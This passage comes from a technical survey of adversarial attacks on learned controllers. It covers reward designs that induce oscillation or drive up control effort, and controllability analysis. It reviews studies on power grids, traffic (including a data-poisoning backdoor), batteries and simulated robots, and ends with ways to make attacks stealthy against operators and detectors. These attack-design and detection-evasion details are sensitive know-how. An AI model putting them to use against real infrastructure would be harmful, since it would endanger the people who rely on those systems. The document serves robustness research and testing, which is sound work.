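To induce rapid switching, the adversary can receive (aₜ − aₜ₋₁)² as its reward, as it did on the five-cell line. At least two rewards can induce a sustained swing. The first rewards the adversary each time the output crosses the set point (the value the agent tries to maintain), weighted by the largest deviation since the previous crossing. Without the weight, a tiny tremble around the set point would earn more than a wide, slow swing. The adversary has to remember the largest deviation, but it can detect a crossing from the positions before and after a single step. If the state includes velocity, the second reward can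 weight each crossing by the speed at that moment instead, since a wider swing at the same frequency crosses the set point faster.

The other possibility is to reward the power of the output in a chosen frequency band. Roberts, Ngo and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for DER Cyber-Attack Mitigation*, measure voltage oscillation in this way. Their method removes the constant part of the signal with a high-pass filter, squares what is left and smooths the result. A simple version keeps a running mean m of the output, updated at each step as

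m ← m + α(x − m)

with α between 0 and 1, and gives the adversary (x − m)². A small α makes m follow the output slowly, so that slower swings also count. To ignore very fast trembling as well, the tester can add a second filter, which adds another number to the state.

The smoothing step matters for a meter that an operator reads, but a reward doesn't need it if the task never ends. In that case, smoothing only multiplies the discounted total by a constant and adds an amount that the adversary can't influence. Dropping it leaves the best attack unchanged and removes one number from the state.

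For growing instability, the usual choice is squared deviation, x², which needs no memory. The table compares four rewards on the mass with d = 0.1. It gives the adversary's average reward per step once the motion has settled, for an agent that acts 100 times per time unit:

| Adversary collects | Added to the state | Constant δ | δ switches at every step | δ switches with the velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
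| (aₜ − aₜ₋₁)² | Previous action | 0 | 0.01 | 0.00005 |
| Largest deviation since the last crossing, at each crossing | That deviation | 0 | Almost 0 | 0.002 |
| (x − m)² | Running mean | 0 | Almost 0 | 0.2 |
| x² | Nothing | 0.0025 | Almost 0 | 0.2 |

The switching reward favours an attack under which the mass barely moves. The reward suits testers concerned about wear on a valve or motor, but a high score does not show how the output behaves.

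Rewarding squared deviation leads to a large swing here only because the mass is lightly damped. With d = 2, the best attack under the same reward holds δ constant, and the mass rests at an offset without oscillating. Heavy discounting can have the same effect even with d = 0.1. An adversary that values only the next few steps always pushes the mass away from the centre. This push opposes the motion during half of every swing, so it adds no energy over a full cycle, and the mass again settles at an offset of 0.05.

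A high deviation score therefore doesn't show that a system oscillated or that the deviation grew. To establish growth, a tester has to compare the amplitudes of early and late cycles. At a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted sum of x² is infinite if the deviation grows by more than about 0.5% per step forever. In real systems and simulations, the growth stops when the actuator reaches its limit or the episode ends. If the episode ends when the deviation passes a set limit, an adversary rewarded with x² may keep the swing just inside that limit to continue collecting reward, as described for lost reward.

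Counting set-point crossings misses oscillation when a system swings around an offset without passing the set point. Measures based on the running mean still detect this oscillation.

### A pendulum that probably fell

Gupta and Yang (2018), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Observer Design in Autonomous Systems under Cyber Attacks*, trained an adversary against a ready-made agent that balances a pendulum on a cart. With the pendulum at an angle θ from the vertical, the adversary collected

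|sin θ| − 0.08

at each step. This is the exact negative of the agent's reward, so the goal was lost reward, in the form of a deviation from upright. The agent observed both sin θ and cos θ, and the adversary altered only sin θ. Gupta and Yang limited the error to twice the normal standard deviation of that reading, or about 0.016, which corresponds to less than one degree near the upright position.

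For about 1,900 episodes, the attack had almost no effect, and the adversary scored close to −80, the value for a pendulum that stays upright for all 1,000 steps. The adversary's score then improved sharply. An episode ended early if the angle passed 0.2 radians (about 11.5°), and Gupta and Yang describe a successful attack as one that pushes the pendulum past this limit, which suggests that the pendulum fell. It may have swung a few times first, since the adversary had to turn an error of one degree into a lean of more than eleven. Gupta and Yang report the adversary's reward and the length of the episodes, but not the angle over time, so we can't tell whether it did.

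A wide, sustained swing would also score higher than a fall under this reward. Gupta and Yang give the adversary's maximum reward as 0, for a pendulum that falls at once, but the reward is positive whenever the lean exceeds about 4.6°, and the episode continues until the lean reaches 11.5°. A steady swing that peaks just inside that limit would earn about 47 over a full episode. Any swing that peaks above roughly 7.2° would earn more than an immediate fall, while smaller swings would lose more reward the longer they lasted. The adversary may have been unable to sustain such a wide swing within its budget, or it may have learned to cause a fall before it learned to cause a swing.

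Gupta and Yang then trained a filter to correct the false readings. It usually restored the agent's reward when the errors were small but failed when they were large. The filter had an advantage in this experiment because sin²θ + cos²θ must equal 1, and an adversary that changes only one of the two readings breaks this rule.

### Tests on power grids and traffic

Russo and Proutiere name inducing oscillations as an adversary's goal but don't test it, and other studies provide little evidence about it. None of the closest studies combines a learned controller as the target, false observations as the attack method, and oscillation as the measured result.

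*Learning to Attack Powergrids with DERs* (Veith, Wenninghoff and colleagues, 2022) gives the clearest case of a learned attack that produces oscillation. The attacker controlled some of the generators in a simulated grid, against voltage controllers that followed a fixed, hand-written rule. It was rewarded for pushing the voltage out of the permitted range. Nothing in the reward favoured oscillation, and voltages near normal counted against the attacker. It still learned to alternate its output, because the controllers overshot when they responded. As with the lightly damped mass, a swing was the most effective way to cause a large deviation.

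The voltage oscillated only in the overvoltage range, so a reward for crossing the normal value would have scored this attack zero. Veith and colleagues note that a different reward might have made the voltage swing to both sides of normal, but that this could have reduced the damage because the voltage would have had to travel further to reach critical levels. A tester who rewards oscillation around the normal value may therefore get a less harmful attack than one who rewards violations of the permitted range.

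The paper also lists several reasons why the result may not carry over to a real grid. The simulation had no inertia and no rules on how fast voltage may change, and it used enlarged generators to make the effect visible. An operator would have disconnected the attacker after the first oscillation. In a related simulation with realistic weather and demand, a pre-programmed version of the attack caused only two or three cycles before the grid calculation failed to converge, so that simulation can't show whether the oscillation would have continued, grown or died out.

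Roberts and colleagues measured oscillation directly, but they trained their agent to defend against it. An attacker had changed the settings of some solar inverters to make the voltage oscillate, and the agent adjusted the unaffected inverters in response. A filter gave the agent a local measure of the oscillation's severity. The same measure would work as an adversary's reward, but they didn't test whether false observations could make the defending agent itself oscillate.

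Chung and Zhang (2026), in *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, did attack a learned controller through its observations. They compared two gradient methods, both of which steer the agent towards the action with the lowest Q-value:

| Attack | Agent's reward | Voltage violations |
|---|---|---|
| None | −7.11 | 650 |
| Fast gradient sign method | −23.34 | 3,000 |
| Projected gradient descent | −19.96 | 5,437 |

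Projected gradient descent caused far more violations but reduced the agent's reward less, so which attack is stronger depends on the measure. Neither measures oscillation. A voltage that stays too high for ten hours and one that leaves the permitted range every other hour for twenty hours both count as ten violations. The controller also acts only once per hour, so the test can't show any oscillation with a period shorter than two hours.

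**Frequency.** Two related studies use reinforcement learning to find attacks on the frequency control of a power grid. *Discovery of False Data Injection Schemes on Frequency Controllers with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) targets a standard controller with a fixed rule and aims to make the frequency unstable. *Continual Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (CARL) of False Data Injection detection* (2024) gives its adversary a deviation reward like those above, based on the total absolute deviation in frequency compared with the deviation without tampering. A steady error and a swing with the same average size would receive the same reward, so a tester needs to see the frequency over time to tell which one the adversary caused.

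In *Inverting Self-Triggered Control* (2026), learned adversaries jam a controller's communication instead of falsifying its observations. The targets include learned controllers for a pendulum, a cart-pole and a small simulated quadrotor. The main measure is the number of seconds of jamming needed per crash. This concerns the third kind of oscillation at most, since a crash shows that control failed but not whether the system oscillated first.

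**Traffic.** In *Stop-and-Go*, Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2020) made a learned controller bring back the traffic waves it had learned to remove. Their simulation has 21 vehicles on a 230-metre ring road. The simulated human drivers react late to changes ahead and then brake too hard, which creates stop-and-start waves. One autonomous vehicle with a learned controller smoothed out these waves in about 50 seconds.

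Wang and colleagues then retrained the controller on poisoned data, which planted a hidden reaction to certain traffic situations. In those situations, the vehicle braked and then accelerated. The waves returned about 25 seconds later, and some vehicles came to a complete stop. The original controller caused no congestion in the same situation. Graphs of every vehicle's speed and position show the oscillation directly, so they are better evidence of it than a drop in reward would be. But the attack changed the controller's weights, so the experiment doesn't show whether false observations within a budget could make an unmodified controller cause the same oscillation.

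The adversary pushing the mass has to act every half cycle, because damping would otherwise stop the swing. On the ring road, one disturbance was enough, because the other drivers' delayed reactions amplified it. The amplitude formula doesn't apply to a system like this, where the size of the swing depends mostly on the system itself. A smaller budget may delay the waves without making them smaller.

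Some real vehicles have the same tendency. In *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019) tested seven car models whose cruise control adjusts the speed to the vehicle ahead. A line of vehicles is string stable if a disturbance shrinks as it passes from each vehicle to the next. They used more than 1,200 miles of driving data to fit a model of each system, and found all seven string unstable. They confirmed this for one of the seven with a line of identical cars.

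Learned controllers can do better at damping oscillations. In *Dampen the Stop-and-Go Traffic with Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020), Jiang, Xie and colleagues trained a controller that reduced its own vehicle's speed oscillation by 54% and that of the human-driven vehicles behind it by 8% to 28%. In *Formulation and validation of a car-following model based on deep reinforcement learning* (2021), five vehicles with the same learned controller followed an erratic lead vehicle, and the last of the five had the lowest variance of acceleration.

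An adversary could use either measure, with its sign reversed, as its reward, and a constant error in speed or acceleration would add nothing to that reward. The tester would still need to take the same measurement without an attack, because in a line of string-unstable cars the last car's speed may swing widely after the leader brakes lightly in normal driving.

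## Raising control effort and reducing controllability

Russo and Proutiere propose a² as the adversary's reward for reducing controllability. An attack that maximizes this reward raises control effort, but it can't lower controllability by falsifying observations alone. Also, a² measures energy only in some systems.

### Why false observations leave controllability unchanged

Controllability has an exact test for linear systems, in which the next state is

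x′ = Ax + Bu

Here u is the input from the actuators, A describes how the state changes by itself, and B describes how the input changes the state. By Kalman's rank condition, a system with n state variables is controllable exactly when the matrix [B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B] has rank n. Its columns are the directions in which inputs at successive steps can move the state, and rank n means combinations of them can move it in any direction.

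Suppose a heater warms one room, and a second room gets its heat only through a door from the first. With x₁, x₂ and u as deviations from the normal temperatures and the normal heater output, a simple model is

x₁′ = 0.9x₁ + u

x₂′ = 0.9x₂ + cx₁

where c depends on how far the door is open. The matrix has the columns (1, 0) and (0.9, c). For any c other than 0 its rank is 2, so some sequence of inputs brings the rooms to any pair of temperatures. With the door closed, c is 0 and the rank drops to 1, because the heater no longer affects the second room.

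The rank doesn't show how hard a state is to reach. For that, engineers use the controllability Gramian, which for T steps is

W = BBᵀ + (AB)(AB)ᵀ + … + (A^(T−1)B)(A^(T−1)B)ᵀ

According to *Optimal Sensor and Actuator Placement in Complex Dynamical Networks* (2013), the Gramian has the same rank as Kalman's matrix, so the two tests agree. But the Gramian also gives the least energy, counted as the sum of u², that can move the system from 0 to a state x_f in T steps:

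least energy = x_fᵀ W⁻¹ x_f

*Centrality measures and the role of non-normality for network control energy reduction* (2018) points out that this energy equals 1/λ if x_f has length 1 and lies along an eigenvector of W with eigenvalue λ. States along an eigenvector with a small eigenvalue therefore take a lot of energy to reach. To warm the second room by one degree in two steps and leave the first as it was, the heater has to add 1/c and then remove 0.9/c, which uses 1.81/c² of energy. This is 1.81 for c = 1 but 181 for c = 0.1, although the rank is 2 in both cases. *Controllability Metrics, Limitations and Algorithms for Complex Networks* (2013) concludes that real actuators, because their energy is limited, can't bring a network to certain states if W has small eigenvalues, even if the network is formally controllable.

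False observations change u but not A or B, so the rank, the Gramian and the least energy for reaching each state stay the same. This is easy to miss because "energy" can mean either the minimum needed to reach a state, as in the Gramian formula, or the amount a deceived agent actually uses, which the adversary's a² measures.

Other attacks do reduce controllability. Disabling an actuator sets its column of B to zero. In the two-room example the rank then falls to 0, but in a system with spare actuators it may not fall. An adversary can also alter the dynamics, such as by shutting the door. *Encoding Impact of Network Modification on Controllability via Edge Centrality Matrix* (2021) studies how changes to a network's connections affect its controllability while the inputs stay the same. One purpose of such changes is defensive, to make a network harder to control from malicious input nodes.

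### Losing control authority

An observation attack can still reduce control authority, the corrective action left within the actuator's limits. Consider an unstable system with one state variable:

x′ = 1.2x + u, with |u| ≤ 1

At x = 5, a full push of −1 only holds x in place, since 1.2 × 5 − 1 = 5. Below 5, the same push brings x closer to 0. Above 5, x grows whatever the agent does. If overheating halves the actuator's limit, the boundary moves to 2.5:

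| Actuator | Recoverable states | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Full limit of 1 | \|x\| below 5 | 1 |
| Derated to 0.5 | \|x\| below 2.5 | 1 |
| Disabled | x = 0 only | 0 |

Recovery also becomes slow near the boundary. With the full limit, the agent can return to 0 in 3 steps from x = 2, but needs 22 steps from x = 4.9.

The Gramian doesn't show these boundaries, because it doesn't account for the limit on each push. Given enough time, the least energy needed to return from x to 0 is 0.44x². From x = 6 that is only 15.84, but the minimum-energy return starts with a push of −2.2, more than twice the limit. *Analytical Factors for Describing the Control Ability of Linear Discrete-time Systems* (2020) defines controllability regions for systems with bounded inputs, which are closer to what a tester needs here.

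Suppose the agent requests u = −1.2x̄, which would bring x to 0 in one step if x̄ were correct, and the adversary can shift the observation by at most 0.3. The next x is then −1.2 times the adversary's latest error, so x never gets further from 0 than 0.36. An adversary whose reward is u² switches the sign of its error at every step. From the second step on, the agent pushes with a force of 0.79 in alternating directions. A constant error of 0.3 moves x just as far from 0, but the agent then pushes with a force of only 0.07.

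Whether the extra effort reduces the agent's authority depends on the actuator. Suppose the actuator's heat h becomes 0.9h + u² at each step, and a protective circuit halves the actuator's limit once h passes 5. Under the alternating attack, h passes 5 after 16 steps. With a slightly smaller attack budget of 0.25, the agent still uses about 70% as much energy per step, but h levels off at 4.4 and the actuator keeps its full limit. An attack can therefore score high on effort without reducing the agent's authority.

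After the limit drops, a disturbance that adds 3 to x pushes it too far for the agent to bring back, which the agent could have done with the full limit. A test without disturbances would not reveal this, because false observations alone still can't move x beyond 0.36 and the system seems to be under control.

A tester concerned with loss of control authority can reward the adversary directly for causing it. In this system, the distance from the current state to the boundary is u_max/0.2 − |x|, where u_max is the actuator's current limit, and the adversary's reward can be the negative of that distance. The state of the attack MDP must then include h, which determines u_max.

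How long the loss of controllability lasts depends on its cause. A saturated actuator recovers as soon as the agent commands less effort, and a hot motor recovers once it cools. A worn gear or an empty battery keeps limiting the agent after the false observations stop.

### Control effort and the distance to uncontrollability

Mandlekar, Zhu and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarially Robust Policy Learning*, connect control effort with controllability, but for a different kind of disturbance. During training, they perturbed the true state and physical parameters such as mass and friction. The perturbations follow the gradient that increases the squared size of the action, contrary to Pattanaik and colleagues' description, because larger actions can lead to instability. This is an early use of a² as an adversary's objective, although each perturbation is calculated only one step ahead. They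 left out their results on false observations for lack of space.

Their argument uses the distance to uncontrollability, which is the size of the smallest change to A and B that makes the system uncontrollable:

d = min over λ of σ_min([A − λI, B])

σ_min is the smallest singular value of the matrix and I is the identity. In the two-room example, d is at most c because closing the door is enough. Mandlekar and colleagues give a lower bound on d for a controller that minimises a quadratic cost. The bound shrinks as a matrix P grows, where xᵀPx is the lowest total cost from state x. They infer that a system that needs more control effort is closer to being uncontrollable.

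A lower bound can't support that inference. Take the system ẋ = αx + u, where ẋ is the rate of change of x, with equal weights on x² and u² in the cost. This system becomes uncontrollable only if the input is cut off, so d is 1 for every α. Raising α from 0 to 10 raises P from 1 to about 20 and shrinks the bound by the same factor, while d stays at 1. For α = −10, the bound as printed is well above d, so it doesn't hold for every system.

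Their measurements are mixed as well. They compared the mean squared action of learned agents in the unperturbed environment, averaged over 100 runs:

| Task | Trained normally | Trained with random changes | Trained with adversarial changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 1.413 | 0.028 | 0.015 |
| Walker | 15.162 | 9.247 | 8.749 |
| HalfCheetah | 5.613 | 4.492 | 5.903 |
| Hopper | 2.152 | 2.637 | 4.608 |

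The changes were to physical parameters. Adversarial training reduced effort on the first two tasks and increased it on the other two, and Mandlekar and colleagues accept that robustness also depends on factors besides effort. They kept only the best of 15 training runs for each type of agent, so a typical run may look different. Changes to mass or friction alter A and B, so distance to uncontrollability is at least relevant to such changes, though not to an adversary that only falsifies observations.

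### When a² measures energy

The square of the action is proportional to energy when the action is the voltage across a resistor, as in a simple electric heater, and to heat loss when the action is the current through a motor's winding. In many electric motors, torque is roughly proportional to current, so squared torque is also roughly proportional to this heat loss.

Mechanical power is torque times speed, so it can be zero or negative while a motor applies torque. A motor holding a heavy arm in place does no mechanical work, though it heats up. When a motor brakes a turning wheel, torque and speed have opposite signs, and regenerative braking returns part of the energy to the battery.

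Suppose an agent's action a is the torque τ, in newton-metres, that a motor applies to a wheel. The motor loses 0.5τ² watts as heat, and the wheel turns at ω = 10 radians per second. A torque of 2 draws 20 + 2 = 22 watts from the battery, while a torque of −2 returns 20 − 2 = 18 watts to it, yet a² is 4 in both cases. An adversary meant to drain the battery should therefore be rewarded with τω + 0.5τ². If it is rewarded with a² instead, it may learn to make the agent brake hard, which recharges the battery.

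Some actions aren't forces. The controllers for four-legged robots in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (2024) output target positions for the joints, and a second controller works out the torques. A large a² means the target positions are far from zero, which may take little torque. With discrete actions, a² can depend on an arbitrary numbering. If a program numbers "push left", "no push" and "push right" as 0, 1 and 2, an adversary rewarded with a² gets 0 for a push to the left and 4 for a push to the right. In such cases, the tester should reward the adversary directly for torque or fuel use.

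Even when the action is a force, energy or fuel use may grow with |a| instead of a². Two pushes of 1 then use as much energy or fuel as one push of 2, although the sum of squares is 2 for the two pushes and 4 for the single push.

### Attacks on peak and total action

*Adversarial Examples for Model-Based Control* (Li, Topcu and Chinchali, 2022) targets the size of the control input directly. Its controllers use optimisation, not a learned policy, to choose actions from a known linear model, a quadratic cost and a forecast of some outside quantity. The attacker falsifies the forecast, while the controller knows its own state exactly.

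In the main example, an operator charges and discharges a battery to meet electricity demand. The cost penalises departures from half charge and the amount of charging and discharging. The attacker knows the controller's model and pursues one of three goals: the highest control cost, the largest single action, or the largest sum of action magnitudes |u| over the whole period. The second goal pushes the controller towards its power limit, and the third towards a limit on total energy.

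Li and colleagues derive the exact best attack for raising control cost when the actions have no limits. The rise in cost is a quadratic function of the forecast error, so the worst error of a given size always lies along the dominant eigenvector of a matrix. The attacker can find this direction from the model and the cost, without knowing the actual demand. For the other two goals, they use a gradient approximation, which may fall short of the best attack.

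The table gives the average increase in each attack's own target, over 120 hours of real demand data:

| Size of forecast error | Control cost | Highest action | Total action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85% | 5.5% | 1.2% |
| 7 | 1,000% | 20% | 4.3% |
| 20 | 8,500% | 53% | 12% |

The abstract gives 13% for total action on real data, but in the results section 13% is the figure for a synthetic series.

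The columns aren't a fair measure of which goal is easiest, because cost grows with the square of the forecast error. Multiplying the error by ten multiplied the increase in cost by a hundred, but the increase in total action by only ten. The highest action is also capped by the controller's limit, which it reached in every case at the largest error, so 53% is the most any attack could have achieved there.

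To raise the highest action, the attacker changes the forecast only in a short stretch around the original peak, while raising the total takes changes at almost every hour. Li and colleagues found that these two attacks don't necessarily increase the control cost, and any increase was much smaller than under the cost attack. An operator who watches only the cost could therefore miss an attack that shortens the battery's life.

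### Electricity, fuel and cost in three simulated systems

Most attacks on learned controllers pursue goals other than raising control effort. *SEBA*'s overview of earlier work includes attackers that use negated rewards, maximise a separate cost or imitate a target behaviour, but none that maximises control effort. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) evaluates its attacks by whether the robot violates safety specifications. Three older studies report electricity, fuel or cost, but none trained its attacker on a².

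**A building.** Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah (2024), in *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, attacked learned agents that charge and discharge a building's battery in a simulation based on recorded data. They scaled each measure so that 1 is the value without a controller. These are the results for an agent with 20 discrete actions:

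| Attack | Electricity consumption | Daily peaks | Ramping (swings in demand) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.89 | 1.09 |
| Untargeted (two methods) | 0.91 and 0.93 | 0.96 and 1.01 | 1.27 and 1.33 |
| Targeted | 3.27 | 2.93 | 17.46 |

The untargeted attacks changed about 99% of the agent's actions, but consumption hardly rose because small changes in the charging rate have little effect on it. The targeted attack aimed to reduce the agent's reward by steering it towards a policy trained on the negative of that reward. This attack more than tripled consumption, but its perturbations were about ten times larger and changed temperature readings by several degrees.

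Broda-Milian and colleagues therefore designed an attack aimed only at switching charging to discharging and vice versa. With a budget of 0.05, it raised the consumption of an agent with continuous actions to 1.24, compared with 1.02 for an ordinary gradient attack. It reversed 96% of that agent's decisions, while the ordinary attack reversed 27%. The consumption of the agent with discrete actions reached only 0.96. A second agent with continuous actions, trained with the same algorithm as the discrete one, was also more vulnerable than the discrete agent, which suggests that the type of action matters more than the algorithm. But that second agent needed a different reward function and 80 times as many training episodes, and these differences could also explain its vulnerability.

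Training against a learned adversary made the discrete agent lose less under attack but use more electricity in normal operation. Even under the untargeted attacks, the adversarially trained agent consumed more than the ordinary one. To judge energy use, a tester has to compare total consumption, because comparing only the increase under attack would favour the agent that uses more electricity overall.

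*Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning based Energy Management Systems* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2020) studies attacks on a learned agent that manages an electric delivery vehicle with a small engine for recharging the battery. The agent adjusts one setting, the expected length of the trip, by −10, −5, 0, 5 or 10. A higher setting makes the engine run more. The squared action, a², would measure how sharply the agent changes the setting, so it would be 0 even while a setting that stayed too high burned extra fuel.

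The attack only tried to make the agent choose a different action from its normal one. On a recorded 40-mile trip that needed no fuel, the vehicle burned 2.65 litres under attack. On a 50-mile trip that needed fuel, the agent lowered the setting when it should have raised it, which left the battery short of charge. An adversary rewarded for fuel use would have had no reason to cause the second failure. The attacks did more harm than random noise on average over 52 recorded trips, but the researchers caution that an attack may not make every trip worse.

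In *Reinforcement Learning Based Penetration Testing of a Microgrid Control Algorithm* (Neal, Dagdougui and colleagues, 2020), the attacker is the learning agent, and the controller solves an optimisation problem every hour. The simulated microgrid has a solar panel, three households and a battery, which the controller switches on or off to keep the cost of electricity low. The attacker falsifies the battery's reported charge, and its reward is the controller's cost. It generally learned to report a charge close to 75%, the lowest level allowed, which led the controller to avoid drawing on the battery and buy electricity from the grid.

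Over 48 hours, the cost rose by between 9% and 348%, depending on the battery's initial charge and on how far the attacker could alter the reading. The largest increase, from $1.06 to $4.75, occurred when the battery started full and the attacker could report any allowed value. The battery's average charge went from 87% to 100%, so the controller never used the battery. Control effort, measured by the work the battery did, fell to zero as the cost rose. An adversary rewarded with a² would have had to keep the battery charging and discharging instead.

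Part of the extra cost isn't a real loss, because the battery still holds energy at the end that the controller would otherwise have used. The percentage also depends heavily on the cost without an attack. When the battery started at 85%, the same attacker raised the cost to $4.41, almost as high as before, but this was only a 78% increase because the cost without an attack was already $2.48.

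## Adding stealth and safety conditions to the goal

An adversary rewarded only for reducing the agent's reward, or only for increasing its control effort, has no reason to avoid notice. The strongest attacks on Ant made the robot run backwards, and an operator watching its speed would probably have switched it off. Lost reward also leaves out any harm that the agent's reward doesn't measure, such as a broken safety limit. A more realistic goal often combines the harm the adversary wants with a condition that keeps anyone from noticing and stepping in.

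### A weight, a limit or fewer perturbations

Suppose an agent normally earns 100 points per run, and the adversary wants it to break a safety rule as often as possible without losing much reward. The simplest way to combine the two is a weighted sum:

score = violations − w × reward lost

The weight w decides which of two available attacks is better:

| Attack | Violations | Reward lost | Score at w = 0.1 | Score at w = 0.15 |
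|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 60 | 4 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 10 | 3 | 2.5 |

The choice switches from A to B at w = 0.12, so two testers using different weights might report 10 violations and 4 for the same agent and budget. The weight is also hard to justify, since it sets how many points count as much as one violation. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, make a similar objection to merging an agent's own reward and safety cost into one number. A weighted sum is practical, though, because it is still an ordinary adversary reward. Apart from a constant, the score is the total of c + wr over the run, where c is 1 at each violation and 0 otherwise, so value iteration works as before.

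Under a hard constraint, the adversary picks the attack that causes the most violations while lowering the agent's reward by at most, say, 30 points. A tester can base this limit on the operator's real alarm threshold. The constraint can also select attacks that no weight would. Suppose attack C causes 6 violations and lowers reward by 30 points. A scores higher than C for every w below 0.13, and B scores higher than C for every w above 0.1, so no weight selects C, but C is the best of the three under a limit of 30 points per run.

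If the limit applies only to the average over many runs, the adversary can do better by using A in 40% of runs and B in the rest. On average, this loses exactly 30 points and causes 6.4 violations. But an operator who checks each run would notice the 40% that lose 60 points. To enforce the limit in every run, the tester has to add the reward collected so far to the adversary's state.

A tester can instead use the budget ε to shrink the set of perturbations, which keeps the attack MDP in its ordinary form. However, ε limits the change to the observation, and how much reward or safety is lost within that limit depends on the agent.

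### How raising the reward can break a safety limit

Liu and colleagues study agents that receive a reward r and, separately, a cost c for breaking a safety constraint. The agent's task is to maximise its expected total reward while keeping its expected total cost at or below a threshold κ. Two differences describe an attack on such an agent:

effectiveness = V_c^(π∘χ) − V_c^π

stealthiness = V_r^(π∘χ) − V_r^π

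The subscript shows whether V adds up costs or rewards. An attack is effective if it increases the cost and stealthy if it doesn't lower the reward, so an attack that raises the reward also counts as stealthy. Liu and colleagues argue that operators usually set a minimum for performance but no maximum, since a vehicle that arrives late looks faulty and one that arrives early may not.

One proposed adversary maximises the cost (g = c), and another maximises the agent's reward (g = r), which adversaries usually minimise. Maximising reward can also do harm. For example, if a car earns a point per metre and must not exceed 10 m/s, the best safe policy drives at exactly 10 m/s. If the adversary makes the speed reading 1 m/s too low, the car drives at 11 m/s, earns 10% more reward and breaks the limit at every step.

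The agent's policy earns the most reward among all policies that respect the constraint, so any behaviour that earns more must violate it. Liu and colleagues call such behaviours tempting policies. The argument holds only if the agent is optimal and the adversary's budget is large enough to raise the agent's reward. If the agent is not optimal, an adversary could raise its reward by correcting its mistakes, without causing any violations.

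They tested both adversaries on simulated robots. In the Run task, the robot earns reward for running but must respect a speed limit and two side boundaries. In the Circle task, it earns reward for following a circle that extends beyond the safe region. Episodes lasted 100 to 300 steps, and the cost threshold in training was 5. The table gives mean reward and cost for agents trained without attacks:

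| Task (ε) | No attack: reward / cost | Maximum-cost: reward / cost | Maximum-reward: reward / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run (0.05) | 561 / 0.2 | 625 / 184 | 625 / 184 |
| Drone-Run (0.025) | 346 / 0 | 340 / 79 | 359 / 79 |
| Ant-Run (0.025) | 703 / 1.3 | 693 / 66 | 714 / 121 |
| Car-Circle (0.05) | 447 / 1.3 | 248 / 39 | 296 / 89 |
| Drone-Circle (0.025) | 707 / 4.6 | 153 / 24 | 122 / 20 |
| Ant-Circle (0.025) | 187 / 4.5 | 186 / 67 | 232 / 81 |

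Both adversaries pushed the cost far above the threshold in every task. The maximum-reward adversary also raised the reward in four of the six tasks, but the reward fell by 34% in Car-Circle and 83% in Drone-Circle. The attack therefore wasn't stealthy in those two tasks by Liu and colleagues' definition, and tempting policies can't explain the violations there.

These two drops also show that the search did not find the best attacks. An adversary that maximises reward can always show the agent the true state, so its best attack never leaves the agent with less than its normal reward. Likewise, no attack can cause more cost than the best maximum-cost attack, yet the maximum-reward attack caused more than the maximum-cost attack that the search found in three tasks. This is probably because both adversaries follow gradients of Q-values that are calculated as if the agent acts normally afterwards,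 an assumption that also weakens one-step attacks on reward.

In Drone-Circle, a simpler attack did better than either. It sought the largest change in the agent's actions, but only in states where the agent already expected a high future cost. It caused a cost of 29 and lowered the reward by only 10%.

Liu and colleagues also tried minimising the reward, and this made the agents safer. In Ant-Run the reward fell by about a quarter and the cost dropped almost to zero, presumably because a slower robot stays within the speed limit. A tester who ran only this attack would have missed the violations.

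Keeping the reward high hides an attack only from someone who watches the reward. Liu and colleagues point out that safety signals such as collisions may be rare, while task progress is easy to monitor. Their Run task doesn't fit this description well, because the attacked car broke its limits during most of each 200-step episode. If it did so by speeding, an ordinary speed sensor would have shown it.

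### Attacks that leave the task solvable

Training against these adversaries lowered the agent's cost under attack, but also lowered its reward without an attack. In Car-Circle, an agent trained against the maximum-reward attack had a cost of 1.7 under that attack instead of 89, but its reward without an attack was 275 instead of 447. The same trade-off appears when the adversary's goal is to reduce reward. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) found that training against the strongest adversary lowered the unattacked return by 32% to 72% on four walking tasks.

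*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, released in January 2026, proposes a limit on the adversary to reduce this price. During training, the adversary may perturb the agent only as long as

Q_attack ≥ Q_worst + α (Q_normal − Q_worst)

The three Q values are the best that any policy could achieve from the current state and action under the attack, under the worst attack allowed, and without an attack. α, between 0 and 1, is the share of the gap between the last two values that must remain achievable. If the best return is 100 without an attack and 20 under the worst attack, α = 0.6 means that a policy adapted to the attack must still be able to achieve a return of 68.

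The current agent hasn't adapted yet and may earn much less than 68. The condition therefore keeps the task solvable, but it doesn't protect the agent's current reward or keep the attack hidden. The paper's impact statement mentions a risk that the agent perceives normal conditions while under attack, but the definition doesn't require the observations to look normal.

The right strength depends on the state. If a narrow bridge is the only way to the goal, a strong perturbation on the bridge makes the task impossible, and the agent learns nothing from failing. In open terrain, the same perturbation leaves room to recover. The method takes the direction of each perturbation from an existing gradient attack and chooses only its size:

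1. A learned critic predicts the return for each of 40 candidate sizes.
2. The method finds the largest size whose predicted return still meets the condition.
3. It draws the actual size at random, mostly below that value but occasionally above it, so that the critic also sees stronger attacks.

Nobody knows the best possible policies for a complex task, so the critic makes its predictions for a slowly updated copy of the agent instead. This makes the guarantee approximate.

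The experiments used observation attacks on HalfCheetah, with three training runs per setting. Agents trained at one fixed attack strength were robust mainly at that strength. Training at random strengths gave broader protection, and the reward-preserving method with α = 0.6 did better still, with higher returns at every attack strength tested and without an attack. The main comparison used a one-step gradient attack for both training and testing, so it doesn't show how these agents would perform against an adversary that plans ahead. Testing on one robot is also a narrow basis for recommending a value of α.

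### Limiting the chance of detection

Many control systems compare each sensor reading with a prediction from a model of the system. Let z be the difference and Σ its covariance in normal operation. The detector computes

D = zᵀ Σ⁻¹ z

and raises an alarm when D exceeds a threshold τ. With one sensor, D is the squared error measured in standard deviations. In normal operation D follows a χ² distribution, which gives the rate of false alarms.

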